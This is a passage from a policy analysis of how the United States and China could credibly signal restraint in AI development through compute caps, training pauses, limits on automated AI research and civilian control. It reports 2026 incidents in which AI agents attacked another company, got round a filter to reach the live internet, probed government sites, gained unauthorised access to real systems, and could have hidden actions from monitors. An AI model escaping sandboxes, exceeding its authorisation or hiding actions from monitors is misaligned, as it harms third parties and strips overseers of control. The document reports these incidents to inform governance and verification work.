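A state that has obeyed a cap for three years cannot quickly recover the lost growth, because it needs land, power, cooling and buildings as well as chips. If American companies kept buying chips at their old pace while installed computing power was limited to 1.5-fold growth a year, then from a stock of 12 million H100-equivalents they could install 6 million in the first year but would have bought 18 million. The 12 million left in warehouses would need about 9,700 megawatts at Abilene's level of efficiency, nearly eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. A rival would probably see construction on that scale long before it was finished.

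A smaller breakout could be much faster. In 2024 xAI said it had installed the first 100,000 chips at its Colossus site in 122 days, using an existing factory building. A state racing for an advantage could prepare empty halls with power and cooling, call them ordinary data centres, and install chips it had stockpiled within months. A cap therefore has to include finished halls, and count chips from the day they leave the factory. The MIRI draft would track every new chip from production to installation and require 14 days' notice before any chip moved. It would also count broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

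Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place makes a breakout easier. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them. No government is likely to go that far to reassure a rival. A cap's reversibility is medium if it covers stored chips and empty data halls, and high if it counts only installed chips. Observability is medium in both cases because undeclared sites are hard to detect, as they are with disclosure.

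### Chips held abroad as a bond

A state could put some of its chips where another government could seize them, so that it would risk losing them if it attempted a breakout. This is one form of the third-party deposit that Patell and Guest suggest. The United States would house a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them.

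If the host returned an ordinary deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait for that date and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because their owner can keep using them remotely, so they can stay abroad indefinitely. As an alternative, Patell and Guest suggest returning the deposit some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

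They see two other difficulties. One is the power-shift problem described earlier, so they suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. The other is that the United States might take the chips back by force. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Patell and Guest designed the bond to stop a state from abusing an advantage it already had. It may work better as a guarantee for a cap, because the host could act while the rival could still defend itself. The bond would have to be large at first, though. With a lead of 7 to 1, the United States would need to keep about 86 per cent of its compute abroad for forfeiture to bring it down to China's level. After three years of the one-sided cap, with the lead at 1.6 to 1, 36 per cent would be enough. A bond therefore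 makes more sense late in a cap than at the beginning.

Finding a host would be hard because Beijing would not trust a close American ally to seize the chips, and Washington would worry that a neutral country might let Chinese spies copy the models running on them. Old chips also lose value as faster ones appear, so the owner would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and far outside what governments would now consider.

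### Data-centre moratoria

Some governments have stopped data-centre construction for reasons unrelated to rival states. Singapore paused new projects from 2019 to 2022 to save energy and land. Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it expected to connect no more data centres around Dublin until 2028. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban, and that December US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium.

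A local ban on data centres provides almost no evidence of national restraint. Residents object to noise, water use and electricity bills whether or not their government is racing to develop AI, and the builder can usually move to another county. Washington's response would be better evidence. If it overrode local bans to get sites for one frontier developer while leaving other data centres blocked, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to worry.

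A national moratorium, by contrast, would slow American AI even if Congress passed it only to keep electricity cheap, so China could lower its estimate of the chance that the United States was on track for a decisive advantage. But a moratorium on new buildings would still allow faster chips in old ones and new construction overseas, and Congress might lift it as soon as the power supply improved. To make it a signal of restraint, Washington would have to extend it to chip upgrades and foreign sites, let inspectors check both, and tie its end to an agreement with China instead of the price of electricity.

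## Pledging to slow or pause frontier training

Unlike a compute cap, a training pledge restricts how developers use computing power without limiting how much of it a country has. A government could leave every data centre running and promise that nobody would train a more powerful model for a time. Companies could keep selling the models they already had, so the state would find this easier to bear than a halt to data centre construction. But the chips would still be in place, so training could restart quickly.

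### Three kinds of pledge

A pause forbids training above a threshold. Pacing lets progress continue, but more slowly or in stages. In a conditional pledge, a state promises to stop if its rival stops. The table gives an invented example of each. The table's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one President Biden's 2023 order set for requiring companies to report a training run.

| | Pause | Pacing | Conditional pledge |
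|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Using more than 10^26 operations to train any model | Any run more than three times as large as the last, until tests on the last model are complete | The same as the pause, once the rival has stopped too |
| Whom it binds | Every developer in the country, including the armed forces | The same | Every developer in both countries |
| How long it lasts | Six months | Two years | As long as both comply |
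| What ends it | A fixed date | A fixed date, or a new agreement | A violation, or notice from either state |

Small changes in wording can make any of these pledges meaningless. If the threshold applied to each run separately, a developer could stop just below it and call the rest of the training a new run. If a pause lasted "until it is safe to continue", the state making the pledge could decide alone when that was. A pacing pledge is the hardest to judge, because a rival does not know how fast the state would otherwise have gone. A state that was racing but had to wait for new chips could present the delay as restraint.

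A conditional pledge does not constrain a state until its rival accepts it. Churchill's proposed naval holiday was such an offer, and because Germany refused, Britain never had to delay a ship. A state that intends to keep racing can make a similar offer on terms it expects its rival to reject.

Once both states accept, though, the condition can discourage cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier numerical example, each state received 7 if both held back, 6 if both raced, and 10 if it raced alone. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over a year, and a cheater races alone for a fraction f of the year before its rival notices and starts again. The cheater receives

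10f + 6(1 − f) = 6 + 4f

This is less than 7 only if f is below one quarter, so the honest state must notice and restart within three months. Even that may be too slow if a decisive lead can emerge within weeks. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state does not benefit from cheating, however slowly the other side responds, because states race only when they expect others to. In that case, the pledge mainly has to convince each side that the other will hold back.

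### What the companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

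The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training got round the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run for good and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

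Anthropic also paused some of its training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Nolan (2026) calls it the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal such a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this pause and an earlier freeze in April, when the company found faults in more than a tenth of its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules it uses for reinforcement learning).

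| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its main training environments | Research on other systems | About a month | Repair and a new review of each faulty environment |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Some other research, including security tests | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
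| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitoring, or a manual review |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the defences |

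None of these was a general halt to AI development. OpenAI's wording in September was also ambiguous. The company paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a finished or partly trained model. "With tool-use" could apply only to inference or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, training without tools could have continued.

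Even the length of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI counts 11 days from 20 September, when it stopped a training run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision on wider training to 25 September, so most of the affected work may have stopped for only six days.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still use it for its own research or let its government use it, so the decision does little to reassure a rival.

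### What a foreign government could see

Almost everything outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI described the July pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier. During those three weeks, a foreign analyst who relied on OpenAI's statements would have thought that frontier training was still paused.

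Watching the data centres might not have revealed that OpenAI had restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time. It did so on 7 August because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber-attack abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the decrease.

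These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 1,000 chips originally in use, the number used by Astra would have fallen from about 255 to 104, while the number used by other models would have risen from 745 to about 873. The total fell by only about 2 per cent, too little for a power meter to reveal the shift. OpenAI similarly concludes that computing power covered by new controls will flow to other uses.

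An outsider also cannot easily tell why a developer is training a model. OpenAI says most of the Astra training that did take place between 20 July and 6 August was to test security improvements, but such a test would look to an outsider much like ordinary training.

Even invited reviewers could not confirm everything. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A Chinese intelligence service would normally have much less access than these reviewers had.

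### Did any of this signal what Washington intended?

The companies acted for safety reasons and on their own authority. A racing government also wants AI it can control, so it would probably tolerate a short pause to repair the controls. Suppose 95 per cent of restrained governments and 80 per cent of racing ones would let their companies stop for two weeks. After seeing such a pause, a rival that had put the chance that the government was racing at 40 per cent should lower it only to about 36 per cent. If the rival thinks neither kind of government would interfere, it should not change its estimate.

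President Trump, however, said after meeting Xi in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He accused those who wanted to slow American progress of objecting to the country's lead over China, and added, "we're going to keep it that way". A Chinese analyst would reasonably treat these remarks as better evidence of state policy than a company's decision to repair its network. Trump opposed global AI regulation again at the APEC meeting in November.

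Anthropic's experience shows how easily a developer can withdraw a unilateral pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if competitors did not make similar commitments. PC Gamer reports that a new version, issued in February 2026, replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language about responsible development and risk management. Anthropic still paused some training six months later, so dropping the pledge did not mean it would never pause.

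That August, many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for greater coordination. Anthropic distinguishes such coordination from one company's decision to put safety ahead of speed, and argues that coordinated pacing should be verifiable and needs both government and industry. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed the case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

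The letter and the essay called for a coordinated slowdown but did not commit the United States to one. The evaluators could still be useful for a later state pledge, because they would already be inside the companies and know what was running. Beijing would probably want some of them to come from countries it trusted.

China's public answer leaves room for cooperation without accepting a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) cites the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the November meeting, in which both leaders called for cooperation on AI. The account includes no specific safety mechanism. Xi's position could lead to a joint pause or to years of talks while both sides keep training.

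An immediate halt by both countries would lock in the American lead, and so would an equal cap on growth. Trump's remark about keeping the lead makes it easier for Beijing to suspect that this is the aim. A fixed limit on the size of training runs could ease the problem. If the two governments set it at the size of the largest American run so far, American developers could not go further, but Chinese developers could catch up. A United States that wanted permanent superiority would find this limit much harder to accept than an immediate halt.

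### How inspectors could check a training pause

**Power draw.** In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. It also stays high through the night, while the power used to serve customers usually follows the working day. A power meter can detect these patterns, but an operator can disguise them with batteries, dummy calculations or other jobs on the same site.

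Inspectors could also look for signs of training by measuring how much data passes between distant parts of a cluster, without reading the data. Chips that are training one model constantly exchange updates across the whole cluster, while a finished model can answer customers from a small group of chips. This method works best for the initial training of a model on huge quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time producing attempts at tasks, which looks more like serving customers. The main training pauses of 2026 concerned reinforcement learning, so they would have been among the harder ones to check.

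**Workload records.** An operator could log every job and save copies of each model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the record at random and rerun the calculation on chips they trusted to check that the results matched. Baker and colleagues think such methods still need substantial research. Companies' existing monitoring might be a starting point. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors. But the system is meant to detect dangerous behaviour by agents, and would need changes to measure the size of a training run.

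Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, the conditions in which inspection has worked before. But the training that OpenAI paused in July 2026 was for models it meant to release, which counts against this expectation. A secret government project might be more distinct from civilian AI, but inspectors would have to find it first.

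A hidden project could also be fast. In the earlier example of disclosure, a rival could not rule out 265,000 undeclared chips, each as powerful as an H100. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 11 days. Even 10,000 hidden chips could finish it in less than ten months.

### Progress that continues during a pause

A state can obey a pause on large training runs and still improve its position. Its researchers can design better algorithms and test them in small runs. A training threshold also does not forbid the state from making fuller use of models it trained before the pause, including to automate research.

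Construction continues during a pause unless the state has also accepted a cap. On the earlier estimates, hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Over a six-month pause, hardware would grow about 1.6-fold and efficiency about 1.7-fold, so the first run afterwards could use about 2.7 times as much effective compute as the last run before the pause. The state would still lose some progress, because some ideas fail only at full scale and its researchers would have gone six months without finding out which.

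How much a state gives up also depends on when the pause starts. A state that pledges to stop just after finishing its largest run may give up very little, since it would have spent the next few months testing and refining that model anyway. An analyst should ask when the last big run ended and when the next was due to begin.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of nuclear tests and then announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain had already planned tests and went ahead with them. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries hurried to complete tests before the talks, and the last two Soviet explosions came in the first days of November. None of the three then exploded a weapon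 for almost three years.

The nuclear test moratorium rested on separate statements, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960, which later gave Soviet leaders an excuse to resume testing. A pause in AI training could face the same problem if an ally of one side stayed outside it.

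At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a weapon on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet one, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Soviet scientists had been secretly preparing for many months before their tests resumed.

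The Soviet Union could keep the formal terms of its pledge while preparing to break it. During the same pause, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. In AI, the equivalent would be research runs kept just below the threshold.

Another of Kennedy's reasons for distrusting informal moratoria was that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen. AI researchers could likewise leave a paused American company for other work, while a government planning to resume training kept its team together. A pause might then set back the restrained state more than the racing one, whereas a good signal should be harder for the racing state to send.

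Nuclear testing was also easier to police than AI training is. Foreign instruments could detect large explosions at once, so the other side knew that the moratorium was over. A state could finish a large AI training run before its rival knew that the pause had ended. In 1963 the three countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others with its own equipment. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

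### How the pledges score

| Pledge | Observability | Cost to a racing state | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's short safety pause | Low | Low | High |
| A six-month national pause with inspections | Medium for declared sites, low for hidden ones | Medium | High |
| National pacing with inspections | Medium for the size of runs, low for whether they are slower than planned | Low to medium | High |
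| A conditional pledge | The same as a pause, once both accept | Low before acceptance, medium afterwards | High |

A government could make a national pause harder to undo by putting the threshold in law and requiring 90 days' notice before any large training run, though the Soviet example shows that a state may give only a day or two of notice. It would be more convincing if operators removed the fast connections between groups of chips and stored that equipment under inspectors' seals. The chips could still serve customers in small groups, but rebuilding the connections for a large training run would probably take weeks or months, and inspectors would see the broken seals. This would lower reversibility to medium for declared sites, although some kinds of reinforcement learning need fewer connections and might still be possible.

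## Limiting the automation of AI research

During a training pause, developers can still look for better methods, and AI systems do a growing share of that work. A government could instead limit automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, train and test new ones. This would most directly address the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, because much of that fear comes from the idea that AI could speed up its own development until a lead of a few months becomes too large to close.

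### How a lead of months could widen

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) describes how automated AI research could accelerate itself. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. AI systems that could replace them could run in enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more, and would then help build AI systems that are better at research. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper estimates that if nothing slowed the process, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

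If the leader's research speed rises smoothly from normal to ten times normal over 18 months, the leader makes about 70 months of ordinary progress in that time. A rival that follows the same path three months later is by then about 25 months of ordinary progress behind, even though it is still three months behind on the calendar. If the rival cannot automate its research at all, it is about 55 months of ordinary progress behind.

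A limit on speed would hold this gap down. If both states follow the same path, with a delay of T months between them, and neither may exceed s times the normal speed, then

gap ≤ s × T

With s at 2, a three-month delay is never worth more than six months of ordinary progress.

The process may also stall. Exame reports that the paper lists several obstacles: models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and compute are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the last two and finds plausible ways around them, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

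Diminishing returns could also slow automated research, because the easiest discoveries usually come first. In a simple model of fully automated research, if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the AI researchers' output, the next doubling takes less time. If their output less than doubles, the next doubling takes longer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends this reasoning to a whole economy, where advances in one field help research in others and higher economic output pays for more research. Both effects can offset diminishing returns.

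Even superintelligence might not be enough for dominance. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, mainly because nuclear arsenals are so hard to disarm. A worried rival may act before this disagreement is resolved.

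### How far automation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public measure of automation in AI research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

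Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-made work is risky.

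In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither claim shows how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. The slowest remaining step therefore strongly affects the overall speed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become that step at Anthropic.

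Researchers also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. Staff surveys may not settle this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

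The newest evidence is stronger, though most of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test scores, information about how Anthropic trains its AI, and staff interviews. After 11 weeks of work, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI explains about 80 per cent of the increase, and it ruled out extra computing power as the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) summarises the results.

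Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It said in its August risk report that its models had not reached this threshold. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now have. METR's range is wide enough for either Anthropic or Cotra to be right, but its findings make it unwise to rely on Anthropic's August statement.

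### What a limit could cover

The table gives five possible promises, with invented details.

| Limit | What the state would promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on research agents | They use no more than 10 per cent of any developer's compute | Better agents do more with the same compute |
| Human approval | A named person approves every large experiment and every change to how models learn | Approval can become a formality |
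| Ban on unaided successors | No AI system designs and trains its successor without people | It forbids almost nothing that developers do today |
| Speed limit | Models improve by no more than an agreed amount every six months | Inspectors must test models that the public never sees |
| Notice at a threshold | The state tells its rival when AI leads half of any developer's research | The two sides may measure differently |

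Scientists from China and the West proposed a red line close to the third limit at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. It would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Because scientists from both sides support it, this red line is a good place to start talks. But Anthropic reports no work at AL5, so a state could accept the rule today and keep all the acceleration that METR found.

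Human approval would have to be limited to a few important steps. Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, while its main after-the-fact monitoring system passed only about 50 cases a week to people. A committee could review the start of a large experiment, but not everything the agents did during it.

GovAI's paper proposes a speed limit, monitoring of high-stakes experiments, and the option to shut them down. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so their support does not commit their employers. Exame reports that GovAI's paper also warns that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. A rival would have good reason to see such an exemption as evidence that the state is seeking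 dominance.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes dangerous. Incentives would push a company that crossed one to move resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI. A state already exercising restraint would give up little by adopting this plan. But the paper also proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, so Beijing would have trouble treating a limit from the same package as evidence that Washington had given up the race.

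A state could also evade a threshold gradually. IAPS calls self-improvement a fuzzy red line and warns that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response. The share of research that AI leads could increase in the same way. IAPS adds that an unclear line can still deter, because a state that does not know at what point its rival will act may stay well short of that point.

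### Why a rival would struggle to see a breach

Research agents and customer-service agents both run finished models, often on the same chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Suppose a company with that many research agents also runs a million similar agents for customers. If it doubles its research agents to 60,000, its total load rises by about 3 per cent, which would probably look the same on a power meter as a busy week.

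The results may stay hidden too. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. METR's findings included scores from three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

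CSET finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures for information, and that recent transparency laws do not focus on research automation. Spies could fill some of the gap. Delaney thinks a few spies in a rival's leading project would give a government a decent picture of that project's abilities and plans. According to AI Frontiers, spying would probably be easier for China, because American labs have poor security and Chinese labs are hard to infiltrate. The United States would therefore need formal checks more than China would.

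### Evaluators, workload checks and interviews

Resident evaluators are the best available check. Anthropic has promised to admit some, who would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor the company's automation figures as well as its safety practices. GovAI's paper recommends embedding auditors in frontier companies generally, and Exame compares them to the inspectors that American regulators place in nuclear plants and banks.

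METR's assessment shows what such people can learn and how little they may be able to tell a rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. But a Chinese official would have to trust an American organisation's judgement of secret evidence from an American company.

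The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of questions, such as whether AI leads more than half of a company's research. A mixed team, including evaluators from countries that the rival trusts, could see the evidence and publish only the answers. This would protect the techniques, though evaluators might still remember them. It would also not cover a secret government laboratory that the team never entered.

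Under workload attestation, a secure chip or server would sign a record of which model ran, for which account, and when. Inspectors could check these records by rerunning a sample of the work, as they could during a training pause. They would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips. Companies would have to either let inspectors see private requests or let them rerun those requests in a sealed facility.

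Such a record is more reliable evidence of which model was used than of what it was used for. An engineer at a bank and an AI researcher may send the same coding request, and a racing state could route research through a shell company that looked like a customer. Inspectors could sample the logged jobs to look for disguised research, but they would miss any work that the operator kept out of the log. If one logged job in 100 is disguised research, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including one. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the disguised jobs they examine, they need a sample of about 3,000 to have the same chance of recognising one.

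A stricter rule could help by confining research agents to declared clusters and counting any job without a verified outside customer towards the ceiling. Inspectors would then have to check who the customers were instead of working out the purpose of every request. They could also ask the developer how each new model was made, because a large improvement that the declared research could not explain would be a warning sign.

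Staff interviews need no new technology, and a researcher is likely to notice when agents take over a colleague's work. But automation reduces the number of people who need to know about a breach. Building a hidden data centre takes builders and electricians, while secretly adding research agents inside a declared one might take only a few managers. Delaney hopes that AI will improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. Better lie detection might also help with these interviews, but states shouldn't count on having it soon.

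### High cost, easy cheating

Accepting this limit could signal restraint because a racing state needs compounding research much more than a restrained one does. A restrained state can put existing models into hospitals and factories and let research proceed more slowly. Suppose the restrained state loses 4 from the limit and the racing state loses 40. If being believed is worth 10 to the restrained state and 25 to the racing one, as in the earlier example, only the restrained state would accept the limit, provided that neither could evade it.

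Now suppose the racing state can secretly keep four-fifths of its automation, so its loss falls to 8. Let d be the chance that the rival catches it. If it is caught, it gains nothing from being believed and also suffers sanctions worth 15. Its expected gain from signing and cheating is

25(1 − d) − 8 − 15d = 17 − 40d

A state can no longer expect to gain from cheating once the probability of detection, d, is above about 43 per cent. The checks can therefore miss many breaches and still deter cheating, but they have to catch the others before the advantage becomes decisive. Sanctions will not deter a racing state that expects to win before it is caught.

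A blanket ceiling would also slow a restrained state's safety work. In a sample week in July, such work took about 12 per cent of the compute for Anthropic's AI-driven research. A government could exempt safety research, but a racing state would relabel its capability projects as safety work. A partial answer may be to count compute as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally, as Anthropic does, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

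If the sceptics are right that automation speeds up research only slightly, a racing state gives up little by accepting a limit, so accepting one is weak evidence that a state is not racing. But its rival also has less reason to fear that automated research will turn a small lead into a decisive one.

A developer could lift any such limit within hours by changing what its agents are allowed to do, and it would still have the models, chips and staff. A state that had limited automation for a year would have lost the progress it could have made, but it could resume at once with models it had improved for customers in the meantime.

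| Limit | Observability | Cost to a racing state | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five, without outside checks | Low | Low | High |
| Inspected ban on unaided successors | Medium at declared companies | Low now, perhaps high later | High |
| Inspected ceiling or speed limit | Medium at declared companies, low for hidden projects | High if research compounds and the checks work | High |
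| Inspected notice at a threshold | Medium at declared companies | Low, since research can continue | High |

Resident evaluators can make it harder for a state to undo any of these limits secretly, though not harder to undo them openly. The agreement could treat expelling the evaluators, or cutting off their access, as a breach in itself. The rival would then get a warning within days, even if it could not yet tell what the agents were doing.

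## Keeping frontier AI under civilian control

A government could also try to reassure a rival by pointing out that private companies or civilian agencies, not the armed forces, own and direct its frontier AI. The rival may fear such a programme less because companies need customers, including foreign ones, and their staff can resign and talk to reporters, while an army plans for war and can order its people to keep quiet.

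An obvious weakness of this argument is that civilians decide when to go to war. The American president, a civilian, commands the armed forces. In China the Communist Party controls both the army and the government, and Xi Jinping heads all three. Civilian leaders could also seek dominance through trade or covert influence without involving their generals. So civilian control should reassure a rival only if it makes the conversion of AI into power over other states slower or easier to see.

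### Five parts of control

Control has several parts, and a government can change one without touching the others.

| Part | What a rival should ask | Where a change might show |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who holds the shares and appoints the managers? | Company filings and new directors |
| Funding | Who pays for the largest training runs? | Budgets, contracts and company accounts |
| Tasking | Who decides what the next model must be good at? | Official targets, and security clearances for researchers |
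| Access | Who gets the newest model, and how long before everyone else? | Versions on military networks that customers cannot buy |
| Requisition | Can the state seize the models or direct the company? | Laws, orders and court cases |

Ownership is the easiest of these to check but probably matters least, because a state does not need to own a company if it sets the company's research goals and gets its best model first.

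### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has put a frightening technology under civilian control before. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved nuclear work from the army to a commission of five civilians. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and bombs at the start of 1947. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb had campaigned against an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission.

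Weapons production continued after the civilian commission took over. The president still decided how many bombs to make and could order the commission to hand them to the armed forces. The stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to roughly 300 in 1950. In late 1949 most of the commissioners opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them within months.

The Act did restrict the military's access to nuclear weapons. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused and said publicly that custody belonged with civilian authorities. The armed forces did not get any of the nuclear cores until 1951. But also in July 1948, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain. Soviet leaders therefore had at least as much reason to be alarmed as to be reassured.

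The Soviet government's actions give no sign that the Act reassured it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and it continued without a break until the first Soviet test four years later. In September 1946, less than two months after Truman signed the Act, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported to Moscow that the United States was striving for world supremacy. Soviet leaders also knew from their own project that a body outside the army could build bombs. Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, ran the project through a special committee, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building later took it over. This evidence is limited, because Stalin would probably have hurried to build a bomb whoever ran the American programme.

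The Act put civilians in charge, but this did not reassure Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the wartime project. The Act's secrecy rules cut Britain off, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a British bomb.

### American companies and the Pentagon

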